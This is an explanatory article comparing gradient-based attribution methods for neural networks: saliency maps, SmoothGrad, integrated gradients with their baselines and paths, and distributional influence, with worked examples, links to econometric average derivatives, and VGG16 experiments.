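# Averaging gradients over data, compared with saliency maps and integrated gradients

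## What does a gradient say about which inputs matter?

Gradient-based explanation methods are used to find out which inputs a trained machine-learning model relies on. An image classifier, for example, takes the brightness of many thousands of pixels and outputs a score for each class it can recognise. Nobody can tell from reading its weights why a certain photograph scored high for "gazelle". One way to find out is to change one input by a tiny amount and measure how fast the score changes. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each input. Methods that use the gradient differ mainly in where they compute it: at the example being explained, along a line to that example from a reference input, or across a whole dataset.

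Explanation methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the methods ranked the inputs in the same order. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see.

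A gradient is computed for a single output number, and most models have many outputs, so someone has to choose the number first. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, call it the quantity of interest. It can be the score for one class or the difference between two class scores, and the explanation changes accordingly. For a photograph of a sports car, they looked for the units inside an image classifier that most influenced the "sports car" score, and found units that responded to the wheel and the side of the car. When they switched to the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the most influential units responded to the hard roof.

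The quantity of interest, f(x), depends on an input x with components x₁, x₂ and so on. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of f as xᵢ changes and the other components stay fixed. It is the limit of the change in f divided by the change in xᵢ, as the change in xᵢ shrinks to zero. The gradient at x is the vector of these slopes. It gives a linear approximation of f near x, in which the change in f is roughly the sum of each slope times the change in its component. How far from x the approximation stays accurate depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient at x alone.

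### The saliency map

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) was an early proposal to explain single predictions this way. The method uses the gradient of the predicted class probability at the case in question. A small increase in a feature would raise the probability if its entry in the gradient is positive and lower it if the entry is negative, and the size of the entry gives the strength of the effect.

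One experiment examined the gradients of a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. Across 4,512 test compounds, nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic had mostly positive gradients, and all five known detoxifying ones had mostly negative gradients. Epoxides, a group of toxic substructures, had positive gradients in almost all the non-steroids that contained them, but gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids. Chemists had known since the 1980s that steroids are immune to the toxic effect of epoxides. A single importance score for epoxides across all compounds would have hidden this difference.

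Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers and called the result a saliency map. Their argument starts from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image it can be approximated by a linear model whose weights are the gradient. To draw the map, they took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel. Bright pixels are those where a small change affects the score most. Computing the map takes one pass of backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training.

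One reason to discard a gradient's sign is that, for photographs, it often depends on the background. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball. A dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients, because brightening it makes it less visible, and a white ball on a dark background would have positive ones, though the ball matters equally in both pictures. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On handwritten digits, which are always white, a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the class, so the sign is worth keeping. Taking absolute values also makes evidence for the class look the same as evidence against it, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017)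 points out.

Saliency maps tend to land on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4% with five guesses per image. The winner, who trained on the object locations, had 29.9%. Their result is respectable for a method that never saw a location in training, and it beat the 50.0% of their own fully supervised entry from the year before. But the box test only measures how well a map locates the object, and a classifier may well use something else in the image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) mentions a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. If the network uses the leaf, a map confined to the butterfly would score better on the box test but be a worse explanation of the network's output.

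Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, since anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need one. In their worst case, a judge reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation of this kind simplifies the model, so somebody can always find an input where it fails, and if one such failure made a method unfaithful, every method would be unfaithful.

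### Influence and attribution

Faithfulness also depends on what the explanation is supposed to be an explanation of. Ancona and colleagues show this with a model simple enough to check by hand. It predicts an investor's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, regardless of the amounts invested. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should therefore choose the second. Suppose the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 (91%) comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. Ranking the investments by their contribution to the final capital therefore reverses the order given by the gradient, though both calculations are correct.

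The gradient measures influence, or sensitivity, in units of output per unit of input. The dollar shares are an attribution, which divides a difference in output among the inputs and is measured in units of output. (Ancona and colleagues call the two "local" and "global" attribution, which is awkward because many authors use "global" for explanations that cover a whole dataset.) Attribution requires a baseline, and the baseline implicit in the shares above is having invested nothing. If the baseline is instead an investor who put $90,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second, the difference in final capital is $20,500, of which the first investment accounts for $10,500 and the second for $10,000. The gradient is still 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second.

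In a linear model, you can calculate each input's attribution by multiplying its slope by the difference in that input. In a neural network, the slope depends on the input values, so anyone computing an attribution has to choose which slopes to use.

Recent work supports distinguishing sensitivities from attributions. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos in weather science. Because they knew the equations, they could derive the expected sensitivities and attributions from the physics alone and compare each kind of method with its own reference. They concluded that the methods answer different questions and do not approximate one "true" explanation. They also found that the network's sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the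 physics where its forecasts were best. Judging an explanation by whether it makes physical sense is therefore a problem, since it can be faithful to a network that has learned the wrong dependence.

### One form for five methods

The main gradient methods fit a single template:

score of input i = average, over some set of points z, of [ weight × ∂f/∂xᵢ at z ]

Each method is defined by the points where the gradient is evaluated and the weight that multiplies it. A weight of 1 gives an influence, while a weight equal to the difference between the input and a baseline x′ gives an attribution. The baseline is a reference input that stands for "nothing there".

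In the table below, SmoothGrad comes from Smilkov and colleagues, and distributional influence from Leino and colleagues. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients (IG), which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) extended to expected gradients (EG).

| Method | Points at which it takes the gradient | Weight | Kind of score |
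|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The input x itself | 1 | Influence |
| SmoothGrad | A Gaussian cloud of noisy copies of x | 1 | Influence |
| Distributional influence | Inputs from a chosen distribution, such as the data | 1 | Influence |
| Integrated gradients | The straight line from a baseline x′ to x | xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the same at every point | Attribution |
| Expected gradients | Straight lines to x from many baselines x′, drawn at random from the data | xᵢ − x′ᵢ, inside the average because it changes with each baseline | Attribution |

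The table gives the signed versions. In practice people often take absolute values for saliency maps and SmoothGrad.

With several baselines, the score depends on whether one multiplies by the weight in the last row, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, before or after averaging. With a single baseline, the order makes no difference because the weight is constant. If two baselines lie at distances 1 and 3 from xᵢ, and the average slope is 4 along the first line and 0 along the second, multiplying first gives 4 and 0, which average to 2. Averaging first gives a distance of 2 and a slope of 2, for a score of 4. Erion and colleagues define the score by multiplying first.

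Some of the rows describe closely related methods. Leino and colleagues note that distributional influence becomes the plain gradient when the distribution is a single input, and something similar to IG when the distribution is uniform along the line from a baseline to the input. IG differs from that last case only in multiplying the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, which also changes the units.

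Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, derived a common form in a different way. They consider fitting a linear model whose slopes match the network's as closely as possible over some neighbourhood of the input. A Gaussian neighbourhood gives SmoothGrad, and shrinking it to a point gives the plain gradient. Scaling the input by random factors between 0 and 1 gives IG. They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that for any linear explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear model overall. That error can be very large for a strongly curved function. It therefore makes sense to ask for the best explanation only after specifying the region it should cover. The theorem does not help choose that region, and the eight methods they treat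 do not include distributional influence or EG.

### A function that goes flat

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input function to show how much the choice of points can matter:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU (rectified linear unit), a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore rises in a straight line until x = 1 and stays level after that.

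| x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 | none (corner) | 0 |

Suppose the input to explain is x = 2. The slope there is 0, so the saliency is 0. This is correct as a statement about influence, because moving x to 1.9 or 2.1 doesn't change the output. But it is badly wrong as an attribution, because it gives x no credit for the output's rise from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, even though x is the function's only input.

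This is called saturation. The gradient is near zero because the output has gone flat, even though the feature helped bring the output to that level. Baehrens and colleagues had already described a version of this problem, using an example in which three clusters of data lie in a horizontal row and the middle one belongs to a different class. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though horizontal position alone decides the class. They suggested using second derivatives, which identify the horizontal direction in this example. But they conceded that this fails where the probability is truly flat, as f is at x = 2, where its second derivative is also zero.

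Large networks saturate too. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gradually blended a baseline image into a real photograph and recorded the correct-class score from Inception V4, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The score rose sharply early in the blend, then levelled off and was barely changing by the full photograph. Almost all the large gradients were near the baseline, but a saliency map uses only the gradient at the full photograph.

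## How do integrated gradients use a baseline and a path?

Integrated gradients (IG) get around saturation by averaging the slopes over the whole way from the baseline to the input, including the stretch where the output is still rising. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of input i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The integral is the average slope for input i along this line.

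The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ comes from the chain rule. Let g(α) be the output at the point α along the line. As α grows, each input changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the output changes at the rate

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

with every slope taken at the current point. Each term is the part of the change that comes from one input. Integrating a single term from 0 to 1 gives the IG score of that input. Integrating the left side gives g(1) − g(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The scores therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property is completeness, and it holds for any baseline.

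In the investor's linear model the slopes never change, so IG gives the same dollar shares as before. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with input x = 2 and baseline 0, the path consists of the points 2α. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 between the input and the baseline gives an IG of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). The saliency at the same input was 0.

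The function has no slope at its corner, x = 1, but a single point doesn't affect an average. With several inputs, corners can cause problems. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that networks with ReLU and max functions may lack the continuous gradient that the integral needs. Take max(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The whole path lies on the crease where x₁ = x₂, and neither partial derivative exists there. The output still rises by 1, but the formula can't divide that rise between the two inputs. Software will still return an answer, using the slope its programmers chose for ties.

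### Computing the average

For a deep network, people usually replace the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Each point requires one gradient call. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 calls usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. On the running function, 5 steps give 0.8 and 21 steps give about 0.95. A single step gives 0 because it uses only the slope at x = 2. Cui and Fan (2026) point out in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that one-step IG with a baseline of zero is the same as multiplying the gradient by the input, which is itself a popular method.

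Completeness provides a check on the number of steps, m. One adds up the scores and increases m if the total is far from f(x) − f(x′). The number of steps needed varies a lot between models. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies the same kind of integral to pathways inside an image network. Starting from a black image, the total was within 1% of the output difference at 8 steps, and the error was negligible at 64. Language models seem to need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports tests with 100 to 1,500 steps, in which Falcon, Llama and Mistral settled at around 500. Qwen converged more slowly, and the experiments used 1,000 steps for it.

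This check only covers the total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the summed scores and the output difference equals the numerical error of the whole path integral. Errors in the individual scores can still cancel. Suppose a model computes f(x₁) − f(x₂), where f is the function from the running example, and both inputs are 2. With a baseline of zero, the correct scores are 1 and −1, but one-step IG gives 0 and 0. Both scores are wrong, yet their total matches the output difference, which is also 0.

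Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the error in IG scores computed with the usual sum. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its gradient stays constant along the line until the line crosses into another piece. They located every crossing, took one gradient for each stretch between crossings and added up the stretches' contributions, which gives IG exactly. They then compared the exact scores with the usual sum on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using the completeness check to choose the number of steps. The scores from the usual sum were off by 24%, 25% and 45% on average.

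This is a serious problem for the check, but less so for the method. Among images that needed no more than 1,000 steps, the scores came within 5% of the exact values after an average of 137 to 269 steps, which is within the range Sundararajan and colleagues advised. Sotoudeh and Thakur also recommend the trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of each step. It needed only 92 to 223 steps on average, although it did worse on some images. On the running function with 5 steps, the slopes at the near ends give 1.2, the slopes at the far ends give 0.8, and the trapezoidal rule gives exactly 1.

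*IG-Lens* (2026) describes another approach, which divides a language model's output probability among its layers. It credits each step along the path with the change in output across that step, so the total is exact even with one step. Using this method to score individual inputs would make the completeness check uninformative, because the total would match however badly the shares were estimated.

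### What the baseline changes

IG divides up the difference between a function's output at the input and its output at the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the quantity to be explained. With the running function and x = 2, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives 0. All three scores are correct, including the 0, because the function has the same output at 1 and 2.

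Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the output itself. They also want the baseline to carry no signal. A near-zero score doesn't guarantee this, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero. If that photograph were the baseline for an image of an elephant, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. For images, they suggest a black baseline. For text, they suggest setting all the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words inside the model) to zero. No real sentence has such embeddings, but training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is a natural limit.

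A baseline with a near-zero score is not always available. When Cui and Fan gave a black image to DETR, a model that draws boxes around objects, it still produced boxes and class scores. They conclude that the input alone should determine the baseline, and that users should read the result strictly as an explanation of a difference. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) instead treats a neutral baseline as one on the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided. For a model that outputs the probability of one of two classes, that would usually mean a score of 0.5, which conflicts with the advice to choose a baseline with a near-zero score.

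A baseline's near-zero score for "gazelle" can also be misleading, because the model may be classifying it as something else. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that an image classifier confidently predicted some class for most of the baseline images they examined.

Because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, an input that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, however steep the slope. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's health risk, partly from blood sugar. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, but if the baseline is also 0, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction that the patient is in danger. Similarly, a black baseline gives a score of zero to the black parts of a killer whale, and a baseline of any other single colour does the same to pixels of that colour.

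In a sense a baseline should work this way, because an absent feature should get no credit. The mistake in the medical example is using 0 to mean "no information" when it is actually an alarming measurement. A typical healthy level would be a much better choice, since it would compare this patient with a healthy one. Average values also have a drawback, however. Higgs and colleagues used the mean state of the Lorenz-63 system as their baseline, and all three variables received little importance whenever the system was near that mean.

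### Four baselines for images

The table compares four baselines from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, with black as 0 and white as 1. The weight is the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

| Baseline | Weight on a black pixel | Weight on a white pixel | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0 | 1 | Black parts of an object always score zero |
| Blurred copy of the input | Near 0 in an even area, negative at an edge | Near 0 in an even area, positive at an edge | Favours edges and fine detail |
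| Uniform noise | Random, between −1 and 0 | Random, between 0 and 1 | Scores depend on the random draw |
| Most distant image | −1 | 1 | Contains a lot of information about the input |

The most distant image replaces each pixel with black or white, whichever is further from its actual value. No pixel can then match its baseline, so the method no longer ignores pixels for that reason. But the result looks like a harsh photographic negative in which the object is still visible, so it represents "nothing there" poorly. A blurred copy is closer to the everyday idea of missing information, but blurring depends on pixels having neighbours. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) notes that features in tabular data may have no such arrangement. Blurring a patient's age into the next column, for example, has no clear meaning. With uniform noise, a pixel can match its baseline by chance.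 Averaging over many draws helps, and so does drawing the baselines from real data, as expected gradients do.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference to measured performance. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, tested IG on 500 ImageNet photographs. Their measure tracks the classifier's confidence as the highest-scoring pixels are added to an image, and subtracts the corresponding result for removing them. With the same model and formula, IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. These scores are weaker evidence that blurring is best, because such tests also have to replace the removed pixels with something. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them,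 and no baseline was clearly best overall.

### Other paths

A straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. For any smooth path γ(α) between them, the score of input i is

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) × γᵢ′(α) dα

where γᵢ′(α) is the rate at which input i changes along the path. The chain-rule argument works as before, so the scores still add up to f(x) − f(x′). As Sarpong and Commey explain, the total depends only on the two endpoints, while each input's share depends on the route.

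Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The function can be seen as the number of pairs that x₁ left shoes and x₂ right shoes make, allowing fractions. The input is then one left shoe and three right shoes, which make one pair.

| Path | Credit to left shoes | Credit to right shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 1 | 0 |
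| Left shoe first, then right shoes | 0 | 1 |
| Right shoes first, then left shoe | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Along the straight line there are always three times as many right shoes as left ones. Only an extra left shoe would make another pair, so the left shoe gets all the credit. When the inputs change one at a time, the calculation needs no integral. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) points out that each input then receives the change in output that occurs while it changes. If the left shoe is added first, it makes no pair by itself, so the right shoes get the credit for the pair.

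The last row is the Shapley value, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They favour the straight line partly because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. It also takes far fewer calls to the network. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, even one order takes 10,000 calls, while IG takes 20 to 300.

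Other researchers have changed the path to get cleaner maps. The straight line introduces an object's outline and the picture's fine noise at the same rate. Kim and colleagues instead break the difference between baseline and input into components and add the largest first. Their scores ranged only from 0.314 to 0.345 across the same three baselines, so the new path made the choice of baseline matter much less. They note that their mathematical argument for the path doesn't establish that its attributions are faithful, and that the same is true of the straight line.

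The choice of path can also change what the attributions measure. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take the activity of genes as input, where some genes regulate others. Its path follows a known causal graph, so a regulator gets credit for its effect on the genes it controls. In a simulation with known causes, this method matched the true causal effects better than rival methods did. But a regulator can receive credit even if the model doesn't use it, which ordinary IG rules out. This helps a biologist looking for the cause of a cell's behaviour but misleads an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

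## What is measured when gradients are averaged over a data distribution?

Integrated gradients explain one prediction at a time, and most points on the path are artificial inputs, such as a photograph at half its brightness. Distributional influence instead averages the gradient over a distribution that the user chooses, typically one of real data. Leino and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018, define the influence of input i as

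χᵢ(f, P) = ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x) × P(x) dx

Here f is the quantity of interest, and P is the distribution of interest, which weights each input x. The formula has no baseline and no factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so each score is an influence, and the scores don't have to sum to any particular value. Leino and colleagues prove that no other measure satisfies their axioms.

Nobody can integrate over all possible photographs of cats, so in practice one draws n examples x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾ from P and averages their gradients:

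χᵢ ≈ (1/n) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x⁽ᵏ⁾)

One pass of backpropagation computes the slopes for every pixel of an example, so the number of passes depends on the number of examples, not the number of scores. The standard error of each score is the standard deviation of its slopes divided by √n, where n is the number of examples.

Suppose the inputs to the running function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), are uniform on 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for half the data and 0 for the other half, so the influence is 0.5. The slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error is 0.05 with 100 examples and 0.01 with 2,500.

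The average slope in the earlier IG calculation was also 0.5, because its path covers the same interval as these data. This overlap can easily happen with a single input, but with thousands of pixels the straight path is a tiny part of the input space and real photographs hardly ever lie on it, so the two averages usually come from different points.

### Choosing the distribution

The same function can have very different influences, depending on the distribution:

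| Distribution of interest | Counterpart for images | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| The single point x = 2 | One photograph | 0 |
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | Photographs of one class | 1 |
| Uniform on 1 to 2 | Photographs of another class | 0 |
| Uniform on 0 to 2 | A dataset in which both classes are equally common | 0.5 |

Taking the gradient on a single photograph is the right choice for explaining why the model classified that photograph as it did. Averaging gradients over a class shows what matters for that class in general, which Leino and colleagues call its "essence", and averaging over a whole dataset shows what matters across the population.

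The last row is the average of the two rows above it, weighted by how common each class is. If nine-tenths of the data lay between 1 and 2, the influence would be 0.1. Two hospitals could therefore use the same model and get different scores for the same measurement because their patients differ, which makes a score hard to interpret without its distribution. TruLens' *Distributions of Interest*, a documentation page for software from the same group, describes the distribution as the set of samples over which the explanation should be faithful.

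Statisticians call such averages "average marginal effects" and have long used them, for instance to report how the risk of a disease changes with age. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) argue against summarising a nonlinear model with one such number, because slopes of opposite sign can cancel. They propose dividing the inputs into regions where the effect is similar and averaging within each, which amounts to choosing several distributions of interest.

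Scholbeck and colleagues also object to derivatives, because people who read an effect size usually have a change of a certain size in mind. At x = 0.5, the running function has a slope of 1, but raising x by 1 raises the output by only 0.5. They would report the 0.5. This seems right for a patient's age or weight, where a step of one unit is meaningful, but it is less helpful for pixels, where one unit can be the whole range from black to white.

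Another shortcut is to take the gradient at the average input, which can differ from the average gradient. For data uniform on 0 to 4, the average input is 2, where the slope is 0. But the slope is 1 for a quarter of the data, so the average gradient is 0.25. The shortcut would be even worse for photographs, because averaging them produces a blurred image.

### The average derivative in econometrics

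Economists were using average gradients decades before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients* (Stoker, 1986) uses them to estimate how several factors affect an outcome when the shape of the relationship is unknown. Suppose the probability that a household buys a car is F(α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂), where x₁ is its income, x₂ is the price and F is an unknown function. The slope is F′ × β₁ for income and F′ × β₂ for price. F′ varies between households but is the same for both of a household's slopes, so the average slopes are γβ₁ and γβ₂, where γ is the average of F′. As long as γ isn't zero, the ratio of the average slopes is β₁/β₂. An economist can use this ratio to work out how much extra income would offset a higher price, without assuming a particular shape for F.

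Stoker also interprets the average derivative as the rate at which the average output changes when every member of the population shifts by the same small amount. This interpretation carries over to trained models. With data uniform on 0 to 2, the function in the running example has an average output of 0.75. If every x rises by 0.1, the average becomes 0.7975, an increase of 0.475 per unit of x. As the shift gets smaller, this rate approaches 0.5.

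The economist's problem is harder in one respect, because the slopes that matter are those of the true relationship between the inputs and the expected outcome, which is unknown. *Optimally weighted average derivative effects* (Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt, 2023) explains that averaging a fitted model's gradients can give a wrong estimate, because a model can predict well and still have the wrong slopes. A decision tree, for example, is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

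Hines and colleagues studied 1,732 patients taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. They estimated two weighted averages of the derivative of INR, a standard measure of clotting time, with respect to weekly dose. For one average, both estimation procedures gave a rise in INR of about 0.002 per extra milligram a week. For the other, four procedures gave estimates from 0.0013 to 0.26, and Hines and colleagues consider the large values less credible. Someone who only wants to explain a trained network avoids this difficulty, because software can compute the network's own gradient directly and the only statistical error comes from sampling. But the resulting average describes the patients only if the network has learned the right slopes.

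### Gaussian data and the best linear fit

When the data follow a Gaussian distribution, the average gradient of f equals the coefficients of the linear model that best fits f. This follows from Stein's identity.

Take one input with mean μ, variance σ² and density p. The derivative of a Gaussian density is

p′(x) = −((x − μ)/σ²) × p(x)

Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p:

∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx = (1/σ²) × ∫ f(x) (x − μ) p(x) dx

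The boundary term, f(x)p(x), vanishes because p falls to zero at both ends faster than any ordinary f can grow. The integral on the right is the covariance of x and f(x), so

average of f′(x) = Cov(x, f(x)) / Var(x)

The right-hand side is the formula for the slope of a least-squares line. With several inputs, the same argument gives an average gradient of Σ⁻¹Cov(x, f(x)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its entries are the coefficients from a linear regression of the model's output on all its inputs.

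With Gaussian data, one could therefore find every average gradient without computing any gradients, by running the model on many examples and fitting a linear regression to its outputs. However complicated the network is, its average gradient is only the slope of a linear approximation and carries no further information about curvature or interactions. For example, if f is the product of two independent Gaussian inputs with mean zero, both inputs get a score of 0.

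For other distributions, the two calculations can give different results. With the running function and data uniform on 0 to 4, the average gradient is 0.25 but the least-squares slope is about 0.16. Hines and colleagues prove that a least-squares slope is a weighted average of the gradient, and that all the weights equal 1 when the data are Gaussian. For uniform data, the weights rise from 0 at the edges to 1.5 in the middle. The running function slopes only between 0 and 1, near the edge of these data, so the regression gives most of that stretch a weight below 1. With data uniform on 0 to 2, both calculations give 0.5, but only because the corner at x = 1 is exactly in the middle.

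Stoker's theorem covers distributions that aren't Gaussian. It replaces (x − μ)/σ² with −p′(x)/p(x), and the average derivative is then the covariance of this quantity with the output. The theorem requires the density to be zero at the boundary of the data, which rules out uniform data. A uniform density has p′ = 0 inside the interval, so the covariance is 0 even though the average slope on 0 to 2 is 0.5. The missing 0.5 comes from the boundary terms, which the theorem assumes are zero. For photographs, the formula would also require an accurate density for natural images, so averaging the gradients is much easier.

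### Opening the network at a layer

The same pixel may show a cat's ear in one photograph and a sofa in the next, so averaging its gradient over photographs reveals little about cats. Leino and colleagues therefore score units inside the network, which can respond to an ear in many different positions.

To do this, they split the network at a layer, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). The function h computes the activations z of the units in that layer, and g computes the quantity of interest from those activations. They call this split a slice. The influence of unit j is

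χⱼ = ∫ ∂g/∂zⱼ (h(x)) × P(x) dx

The gradient is now with respect to the unit's activation, at activations that inputs from P actually produce.

The running function has one hidden unit, z = ReLU(1 − x), and its output is 1 − z. The unit's influence is −1 for any distribution, even if all the data is at x = 2, where the influence of x is 0. There the unit is inactive and a small change in x wouldn't activate it, but any activation would lower the output. The saturation occurs between the input and the unit, so a slice taken after it doesn't show it. A unit's score and a pixel's score therefore measure different things, even for the same network and data.

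The formula also covers comparative quantities of interest, such as the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score. Because differentiation is linear, a unit's influence on this difference is its influence on "sports car" minus its influence on "convertible". A wheel detector that raises both scores equally has an influence of 0, which helps explain why this comparison highlighted the roof and not the wheels.

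### Tests on VGG16

In experiments published in 2018, Leino and colleagues used VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, and five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. In one experiment, they switched off the 4,096 units of the first fully connected layer, starting with the most influential, and recorded how fast the score for the predicted class fell. They ranked the units separately for each photograph and also once for the whole class, by average influence. For comparison, they removed pixels in the order given by integrated gradients, again using both individual and class-average rankings.

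Switching off units lowered the score faster than removing pixels did. The class-average ranking worked almost as well as the individual rankings for units, but much worse than them for pixels.

The small gap for units is good evidence that VGG16 uses many of the same units for different photographs of a class. The comparison with IG is much weaker evidence, because the two arms differ in both the scoring method and whether units or pixels are scored. A class-average ranking of pixels would do badly with almost any method, since objects move around between photographs. The percentages also aren't equivalent, because 1% of the layer is about 41 units while 1% of the input is about 1,500 pixel values. Setting scattered pixels to zero produces a strange image, whereas zero is an ordinary activation for a unit that follows a ReLU. A fair comparison would rank the same units with both methods.

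In the other experiment, Leino and colleagues built "class experts". For each class, they kept the units with the most positive and the most negative average influence and set the rest of the layer to zero. They used the reduced network only to decide whether a photograph belonged to that class. The table gives recall, the share of the class's photographs that the classifier recognised.

| Class | Original network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation |
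|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Precision was 1.0 throughout, so none of these classifiers gained recall by accepting photographs of other classes. The best influence experts used less than a quarter of the layer, and as few as 1% of the units could match the original network. Experts chosen by average activation needed at least half the units to match it, and those with about 1% of the units recognised nothing.

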